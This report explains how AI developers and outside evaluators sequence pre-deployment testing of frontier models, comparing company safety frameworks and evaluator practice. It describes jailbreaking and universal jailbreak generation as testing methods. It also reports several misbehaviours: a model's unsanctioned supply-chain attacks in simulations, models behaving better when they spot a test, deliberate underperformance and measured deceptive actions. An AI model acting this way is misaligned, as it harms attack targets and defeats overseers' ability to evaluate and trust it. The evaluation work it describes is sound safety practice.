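# How frontier AI developers and outside evaluators divide pre-deployment testing into stages

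## What happens between training a model and releasing it

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, the developer does most of this work. It also gives access to a few outside evaluators (government institutes, non-profit organisations and specialist firms), which run their own tests and report the results to the developer and sometimes to the public. Several of these evaluators explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no shared standard governs how they work with the companies. Developers and outside evaluators also do not divide the work into the same steps. This section follows a model from the start of its training to its public release to show where those steps can fall.

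### From pretraining to general release

A language model starts out as a network whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the network over weeks or months, adjusting the parameters until the network predicts the next fragment of the data well. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

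In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into a product by training it further on narrower material, such as sample answers, ratings of the model's own answers and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from this phase. A test at the end of pretraining can therefore miss a skill that the model gains weeks later.

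During both phases, the developer saves copies of the parameters at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete, working model. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has the model, and OpenAI lists encrypting checkpoints among the steps it took to secure the development of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Testers can also use checkpoints, so testing can begin before training ends. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, proposed testing during training whenever a model passes the previous best scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

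Next, and sometimes while training is still going on, the company's own staff use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments. This is called internal deployment. Harm is possible even though no customer has the model yet, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by systems that operate on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. For Astra, OpenAI placed a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which can hold a model back, before internal use.

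Internal use can begin while a model is still being trained. OpenAI started to train another model on 28 August 2026 and soon announced that the model had solved a famous mathematical problem, in an effort that involved 10,000 copies running at once. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calculates from the company's dates that this effort began on 1 September, four days into training, and ended on 5 September, and objects that nobody could have known by then whether such a model would act as its makers intended. The dates of the effort are inferred, but OpenAI itself described the training as ongoing.

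After internal use, developers give selected customers or testers access in a limited release, then move to general release. Astra went through both stages within days. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. On 1 September OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), reporting that the model, with the right tools and access, could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on OpenAI's models to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI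 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers.

After general release, the developer may connect the model to web search, enable it to take in longer documents, or let customers train it further, and outsiders may find new ways around its safeguards. The AI Security Institute treats each of these as a reason for another round of tests.

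### What the tests measure

A capability assessment tests whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of its safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the usual targets as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The simplest assessments are exams. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. To measure hacking skill, AISI hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system and counts the attempt a success if the model finds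 it.

Other methods need people and cost more, but they are more realistic. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model in open-ended conversation. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people helped by the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. The AI Security Institute warned that automated tests do not mirror real use and that nobody should base strong claims on them alone.

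A mitigation assessment tests whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to proceed. Safeguards include the model's refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitors, and limits on who has access. The tester acts as an attacker, taking a request the model should refuse and rewording it until the model answers or the tester gives up. A wording that works is called a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts, includes one from February 2026 on an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work for many requests, against the best-defended systems. In DualChem, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, which is evidence about their safeguards regardless of how much chemistry they know. Some developers run capability and mitigation assessments as two successive stages.

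Behaviour tests, or alignment tests, examine what a model chooses to do. While a capability test for hacking instructs the model to break into a system, an alignment test gives it some other job and records whether it breaks in when it has the opportunity. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

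These are the hardest results to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, was less pessimistic. He doubted that results apply much outside the test setting, but he saw fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. The two positions are compatible, because such evidence can be good for today's models but weaker for later ones that are better at spotting tests.

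Every capability result also depends on how hard the tester tried. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the best performance that a model can give. The AI Security Institute names several ways to do it:

- rewording the prompts;
- adjusting settings such as the one that controls how varied the answers are;
- training the model further on the subject of the test;
- breaking through safeguards that hide an ability;
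- building software around the model that gives it tools and lets it try repeatedly.

That surrounding software, together with the prompts and tools, is the harness. The budget also affects the score, since AISI and the security firm Irregular found that recent models need to process very large amounts of text before their cyber capabilities become visible. A low score therefore shows only that this tester, with this harness and this budget, did not get the model to succeed. A score can also be too high if the tester tunes the harness on the same tasks that later count towards it, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart. In 2024, AISI wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most a determined user might get out of a model.

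Developers publish two kinds of document about their tests. A safety framework is a policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the cyber capability that the company found in Astra is "Critical", a level that calls for stronger safeguards both during development and before release. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, and it includes test results. NPR found that system cards often give few details, so it can be hard to tell how the company arrived at those results.

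### Who does the testing

The most important developers here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have all worked with the AI Security Institute to test their most advanced models. They own the models, set the terms of access and, in nearly every case, decide on their release.

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is not a regulator and does not issue safety certificates. It describes itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight" (quoted in Buckley, 2024, *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*).

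The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, a change announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national-security risks. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

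Four private organisations appear repeatedly in the developers' system cards. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how far models can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could escape control. Apollo Research looks for deception, particularly models that pursue hidden aims while appearing to comply. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests whether models have knowledge and skills in biology that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Irregular tests models' ability to attack computer systems. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field comprises a few dozen organisations worldwide.

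### How outside testing began

The practice took shape with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it engaged more than fifty outside experts to look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. It also gave early versions to the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit. The team, which later became METR, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Governments became involved in November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that the UK had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, several countries and leading companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next models, according to the UK's new AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI had begun pre-deployment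 tests by February 2024. It signed a partnership with its American counterpart in April, and by the end of the year the two had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK's access to models has remained voluntary. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described it that way in October 2026, when AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

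### Three terms without a settled meaning

Developers and evaluators use the same terms for these stages but often mean different things by them. The clearest example is "pre-deployment". OpenAI's alignment evaluation of Astra and SecureBio's biology tests were both pre-deployment tests, but the first came before internal use and the second before public release. The release date is also open to dispute. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed", although access was only starting that day, with a limited set of organisations. An evaluator who began work the next morning could reasonably have claimed to be testing either before or after release.

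The term "final version" is also imprecise, because a developer may test a model, fix what the tests reveal and test again. The first round's results then describe a version that no customer will use. Outside evaluators often test an intermediate version too. In 2025 the AI Security Institute ran alignment tests on what it called a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It had earlier considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available sooner and similar enough to the released model, but it left open what would count as "similar enough".

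A developer can say "testing complete" once it has the evidence it wants for a release decision. By then, an outside evaluator may have stopped only because its access ran out, or may still be working. SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra assessment to fit the few days available before release. On 28 September, twenty-five days after the first customers got access to Astra, AISI published its findings on the model's unsanctioned attacks.

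## How developers order their own tests

Developers usually assess what a model can do before they assess its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes this order as typical of the industry's safety frameworks. Companies differ on what triggers each step, when it happens and what they document afterwards.

### Capability first, safeguards second

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm. The developer uses it to set a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer's own assessment team then tests the AI model against that threshold. The second stage begins only if the model crosses it. In that stage, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges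 whether the residual risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable for further training or for release.

Developers test a model's capabilities before its safeguards partly because safeguards interfere with capability tests. A refusal can look the same as an inability, so under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, even if the company has to make one specially. A mitigation assessment needs a model with its safeguards switched on. Testing capabilities first also helps developers avoid building expensive safeguards against a danger that the model does not pose.

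The capability assessment can itself take several steps. In an April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three methods. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with older ones. In biology, for example, the developer can stop there if the new model scores consistently lower on benchmarks than a model it has already judged safe. Otherwise, it can move on to a bottleneck assessment, in which experts identify an obstacle for would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model can help a novice overcome it. If no obstacle seems to remain, the developer can run a threat simulation, such as a human uplift study in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for the core steps of an attack. The Forum adds that developers often mix these methods or run them in parallel.

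A relative assessment can also clear a model that is no weaker than its predecessors. If the new model performs about as well as an older one that safeguards have made safe, and the developer will give it similar safeguards, the Forum accepts this as evidence of acceptable risk, so the developer can rely on the older model's mitigation assessment. OpenAI's framework allows something similar, since it applies only when a model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Relying on earlier work in this way saves a great deal of effort, but it assumes that safeguards that worked on one model will work equally well on the next.

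The second stage also varies between frameworks. According to the Forum, some list the safeguards or security measures that a model must have once it reaches a threshold, while others require the developer to reassess overall risk after adding them. A developer that only has to follow a list can meet its own requirement by installing what is on it, without showing that the safeguards are enough, as a reassessment would require.

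### When the tests run

Developers do not run the full set of tests on every model they train. Some companies with many research groups set a limit on training compute, measured in floating-point operations. They skip the full tests for a model below the limit unless it has specialised abilities, for example because it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Above the limit, research and assessment staff look for training runs that may bring a large jump in capability. The signs include a planned major launch, a new architecture, and methods that get more out of the same computing power. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically also skip the full tests for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks, and it treats the early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk.

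This relies heavily on forecasts, so some developers also watch leading indicators during training. These are quick, mostly automated measures, such as benchmark scores or perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the results depart sharply from the pattern of earlier generations, the assessment team can investigate at once. If it confirms a dangerous capability, the developer can tighten security for the rest of training and before any staff use the model. An unexpectedly low score is also a warning, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately. But the Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict from a benchmark gain what a model will be able to do in the real world.

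How early developers should run thorough tests depends on the danger. A criminal with few resources needs public access to a model, so the developer can leave tests for that kind of misuse until shortly before release. Tests for autonomy and deception are more urgent, because a model with these capabilities could take unexpected actions during training or undermine the assessment. Tests for capabilities that a well-equipped attacker would want are also more urgent, because the attacker might steal the model before its release. However, early tests such as benchmarks run before post-training may reveal little about a model.

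Near the end of development, how long testing takes depends on the method. A relative assessment takes days. For a model close to a threshold, a bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the version it will test, and longer if the first findings need more investigation. Threat simulations are so demanding that the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, instead of for every release. A developer's most realistic evidence may therefore come from a different model than the one it is about to release.

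Developers sometimes give outsiders access before they finish testing. When early results indicate minimal risk, a developer may share the model with red-teamers or trusted partners, or try it with a controlled group of users. Some developers install safeguards meant to be strong enough for any plausible test result, then finish the detailed tests during a limited release. This approach is reasonable when the main danger is misuse by people who do not yet have access. It helps less with sudden, severe harm, which would occur before the developer could withdraw the model.

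### The companies' own sequences

OpenAI's framework follows the two stages closely. Before release, the company runs each covered model through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with preset scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes other conditions, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

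The level of the threshold determines when safeguards must be ready. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework also covers internal-only systems that can act on their own and represent a substantial advance. If a model might pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI commits to testing a suitable checkpoint.

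OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. It replaces the two levels with three numbered tiers, although it defines the top cyber tier in almost the same words as "Critical". OpenAI puts the results in a Model Report. Every six months it decides whether to update the report for its most capable models, but it need not do so if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may address this risk better than model evaluations before release, so the risk largely falls outside pre-deployment testing.

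In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a different set of stages, dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance. The Forum uses "stage" to mean a kind of test, while OpenAI now also uses it to mean a setting in which people use the model, and repeats both kinds of test in each setting. Repeating them makes sense because the dangers change from one setting to the next. During research, staff train and test the model in isolated environments, and OpenAI relies mainly on that isolation and on monitoring. Once employees use the model, it may reach the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own alignment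 and on real-time monitoring.

It is not yet clear how these three stages fit with the Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework and wanted to build in safeguards earlier in development. It does not appear to have published the new version.

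Anthropic has moved further from the original approach. Under earlier versions of its policy, a model that reached a capability threshold had to have a corresponding set of safeguards, and the company reported separately on the capabilities and the safeguards, a practice OpenAI later adopted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect as version 3.0 on 24 February, centres instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. Notes on the AI Safety Levels, the graded sets of protections central to the old policy, are now in an appendix. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July with the same main parts.

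The Roadmap sets goals for Anthropic's safety work. In April, the company reported that it had met two of them by starting two ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention rules could improve safeguards. Neither goal depended on a model crossing a threshold. Work on safeguards can therefore follow its own schedule, which avoids some of the delay in the two-stage process but ties required responses less closely to test results.

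Opinions differ on whether this is an improvement. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, supports the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It adds that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi identifies flexibility as the policy's basic design principle and objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Both points can be true, since a promise the company would not have kept gave outsiders false assurance, but a flexible policy gives them less to hold the company to.

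The fullest comparisons of Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's policies date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed those policies since. One is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

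Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The company relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. For misalignment, however, it calls its levels exploratory and sets no criteria for accepting the risk and going ahead when a model reaches one.

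Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. Stelling and colleagues observe that the word "uniquely" makes the result depend on what people can already do with other tools. If the model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta says it will stop development. xAI relies more on numerical benchmarks than most developers. It wants to prevent harm that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down in response.

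The table sets the five companies side by side. Its last three rows rest on the December 2025 comparisons.

| Company and framework | What triggers the next step | Stages or levels | Documents | Where outsiders enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), with the stages of November 2026 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development. A safety review before each new setting | Scalable evaluations and deep dives; research, internal deployment, external deployment | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report, Model Report | Deep dives and attacks on safeguards, if OpenAI thinks them warranted |
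| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Rules on the scope and timing of Risk Reports; before version 3, a capability threshold | AI Safety Levels, now in an appendix | Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports | External review of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | A Critical Capability Level | Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Safety cases | Optional advice on safeguards |
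| Meta: Frontier AI Framework | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Moderate, high and critical risk | Unclear | Experts, "where relevant" |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds on benchmarks | Malicious use and loss of control, as categories of risk | No structured report to senior management | Possible reviewers, with stated levels of access |

### Where the sequence breaks

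At the highest capability levels, developers often don't know which safeguards they need by the time a model crosses a threshold, though the two-stage order assumes they do. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for any Critical capability. Its framework required the company to halt further development in such a case until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capabilities (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company was still rewriting the framework, so it had this result before it had a public standard for judging the safeguards. Despite its pause, it allowed Astra training and evaluations that met its tightened security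 rules to continue.

Other companies besides OpenAI also left the top of the scale open. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy at the time described the safeguards for its third safety level only by the results they should achieve, and set no standard for those of the fourth. Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include". None of the twelve companies set a measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Without a pass mark, even a mitigation assessment with careful measurements can leave someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues accept that such discretion may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain, but they object that outsiders cannot predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

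The frameworks are also vague about how often to test. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on evaluation frequency because they did not commit to a regular schedule. Anthropic received 100%, as the only company to state the interval both in time and in growth in computing power. That score was for a policy it replaced two months later. Naver, a South Korean company, received 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. METR counted nine companies whose policies address the timing and frequency of tests, but it recorded only whether a policy covers the subject at all, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule. A promise to test "before deployment" meets METR's criterion but sets no date for retesting a model that stays inside the company for months, or one already on sale that has acquired better tools.

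Stelling and colleagues based their scores on documents and did not observe what the companies do, so a company may test less often than it promises, or far more often. They also acknowledge that their method involves subjective judgement. The low scores are good evidence that outsiders cannot know when companies test, but only weak evidence that the companies have no schedule.

Even with a good schedule, a developer rarely observes directly that a model has crossed a threshold. No company will let a model help build a working pathogen to test whether it can, for example. OpenAI's automated tests measure proxies, from which its Safety Advisory Group infers the real capability, and the company treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI also notes that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that doing well on them does not show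 that it has. In some cases where OpenAI could not rule a capability out, it has treated the model as having crossed the threshold, even without direct evidence. It did this for biology in 2025 and for Astra in August 2026.

This rule is cautious because it brings in safeguards sooner. But a company's classification of a model may then reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities. As models reach the top scores on the available tests, "cannot rule out" will become a more common result.

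Developers also extrapolate before training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Small runs are much easier to contain and can reveal faults in the safeguards, but they are less informative about abilities that appear only at the larger scale, so developers test again later.

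### What outsiders add to each stage

Developers can carry out both stages with their own staff. The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors three functions (confirmation, robustness and supplementation) and holds that all of them complement internal work and never replace it.

Confirmation means checking what the developer has done. In a capability assessment, an outside biologist might examine whether the questions about laboratory work test the skill whose absence holds novices back. In a mitigation assessment, a reviewer might ask whether the evidence shows that safety training has reduced harmful answers to an acceptable level. The most direct way to confirm a result is to repeat the test, which assessors usually do when the result is surprising or close to a threshold. To do this, they need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits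 are often difficult to provide.

Assessors can also check the work without running any tests. A methodology review examines the design of an evaluation and is most valuable early on, while the developer can still change it. A holistic review traces the argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, and often comes last. It can expose circular reasoning, or show that the developer has treated a failure to find danger as proof of safety. An outsider who arrives a few days before release has missed the best time for a methodology review and may lack the finished documents for a holistic one. Neither review will discover a new way around the safeguards, because the reviewer only reads documents.

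For robustness, assessors apply their own methods, which work best with different access in each stage. In the capability stage, they run open-ended assessments, such as METR's AI research tasks or Apollo Research's tests for deception. A version of the model with limited safety training can help them see the model's underlying abilities. In the mitigation stage, they attack the safeguards, so they need a model with representative safeguards in place. They also benefit from a list of known weaknesses, which saves them from finding the same ones again.

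In supplementation, outsiders work on the developer's own assessment. A biosecurity specialist may help write the threat model, or a firm may supply extra testers during a busy period. This can improve the tests considerably, but it does not provide an independent check. If a system card only names an outside organisation, readers cannot tell whether that organisation examined the developer's work or contributed to it.

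The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that a model near or above one may also need robustness testing. Under this approach, the developer has to assess the model's capabilities first, because the result determines how much outside scrutiny the model gets. OpenAI followed this order with Astra. After its preliminary tests, it announced that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. If a developer's internal tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may also fail to bring in the outside evaluators most likely to find it. Companies could guard against this by committing to outside tests whatever their own results, but Stelling and colleagues found that third-party involvement in capability evaluations remained discretionary. They also scored all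 twelve companies zero on a related promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

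## How outside evaluators order theirs

An outside evaluator does not hold the model, knows little about how the developer trained it, and has no automatic right to publish its findings, so an external evaluation includes several steps that an internal one can skip. The usual sequence is to agree on a question, sign a contract, set up access, choose tests, fit a harness, run the tests, debug them, report preliminary findings, send the developer a draft, and publish. Evaluators overlap or reorder some of these steps, for example by choosing tests before they have access.

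*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is an international guide to the technical steps. The Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide covers ready-made automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It leaves out tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps), attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, expert assessments and human uplift studies. Its last step is debugging, and it doesn't cover contracts, the developer's review or the interpretation of results.

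The Network considers many of its practices useful for agents too. Its members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, the guidance is least detailed for agent tests, which are mostly what METR and Apollo Research run.

### Agreeing on a question and a contract

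The Network advises evaluators to decide before testing why they are testing, exactly which ability they want to measure, and why the chosen test measures it. "Is this model dangerous in cyber?" is too vague. AISI narrows such questions with a risk model, which traces a path from an ability to a harm. If the path begins with an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and evaluators can take them from recorded conversations. AISI also found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of cyber, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

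To choose well, an evaluator needs to know the developer's thresholds, release plans and upcoming decision. The French institute INESIA, whose advice the AI Security Institute summarises, recommends working out which results would change the next step. Without that information, an evaluator may measure an ability accurately but produce a result nobody can use. Limited cooperation also narrows what an evaluator can test. In November 2025, METR left sabotage of the developer's own work by AI systems out of its evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration.

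The contract between developer and evaluator sets what each side keeps secret. METR evaluated Codex-Max under a standard non-disclosure agreement, which let OpenAI share technical details that METR could not pass on. Without one, an evaluator would mostly have to rely on public information. Evaluators also need to protect their test questions. If a developer records them and they end up in a later model's training data, that model may score well without having the ability being tested. AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries. METR got only part of this protection. To see Codex-Max's reasoning, it had to use versions without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer stores none of the exchange, so OpenAI might have kept a record of METR's tasks.

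### Setting up access and security

AISI asks for both the version of a model that customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. It also asks to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the developer's testers. The two versions can behave very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that Apollo Research recorded deceptive actions in roughly 4% of its test runs with the main reasoning model and in 28% with the helpful-only version. An evaluator could have missed most of that behaviour if it had tested only the customers' version, and would have overestimated how much of it customers would encounter if it had tested only the helpful-only version.

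In return, the developer needs to trust the evaluator with an unreleased model. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which model METR has, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They work in a secret copy of METR's code, and other colleagues can't see the model's answers. METR also warns staff against denying that they have access to a model, because a denial can reveal what they do have. AISI uses one codename for the company and another for the exercise.

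These precautions make it harder to ask a colleague for a second opinion, but at least one evaluator has been attacked. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

### Choosing tests and fitting the harness

The Network suggests starting with a survey of public benchmarks and reading the questions by hand where possible. Evaluators of frontier models should look out for saturated tests, on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart. They should also decide deliberately whether to automate the grading, since automation favours abilities that a machine can score easily. If they use a language model to grade, they should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.

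The choice of tests also depends on time. In 2024 AISI described three tiers:

- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert red-teaming, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests include full expert red-teaming and sometimes a human uplift study, and take several weeks.

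A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next, so testing a model that needs all three could easily take more than a month. AISI called the scheme its ideal end state and did not yet know how far light tests could replace the heavier ones. If the light tests missed a danger, it would not trigger the heavier tests.

To save time, AISI prepares as much as it can before the model arrives. It writes, reviews and approves the experiments and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. This is a form of preregistration, which means fixing a study's design before collecting data. AISI leaves the final prompts and settings open because they depend on the model. The developer helps by giving early notice, because an evaluator that hears about a model only when access begins must use whatever tests it already has.

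Once it has access, the evaluator adapts its harness to the model. The Network recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour, about 70–80% of the total for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator should not look at the reserved questions while tuning. This makes the final score less precise, since it rests on fewer questions.

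Evaluators need the developer's advice on tools and settings because the developer usually knows best how to get good results from its model, but the developer's own harness does not always produce better results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by having the model attempt software tasks of many lengths and fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates task length to the chance of success. Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's harness, but below an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness. The task sets were not identical, but METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

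### Running and debugging

A full run is expensive, so the Network advises starting with small runs to find faults. Evaluators should run each question several times, since a model's answers vary even with its randomness setting at zero. They should also keep complete logs and label each run with the model version and settings. If the scores differ substantially from the developer's, something such as a faulty configuration may be degrading the model's performance. Without the developer's results for comparison, the evaluator could mistake this poor performance for a lack of ability.

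Above all, the evaluator needs a model that stays the same. METR's log of its Codex-Max evaluation records how difficult this can be:

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets access to its reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 | METR gets another checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI confirms that the second checkpoint is final |
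| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected it and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR collected its results for the final checkpoint after the warning, so it had about two days to repeat the work before sharing a first version of its report. It published the report on 19 November, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

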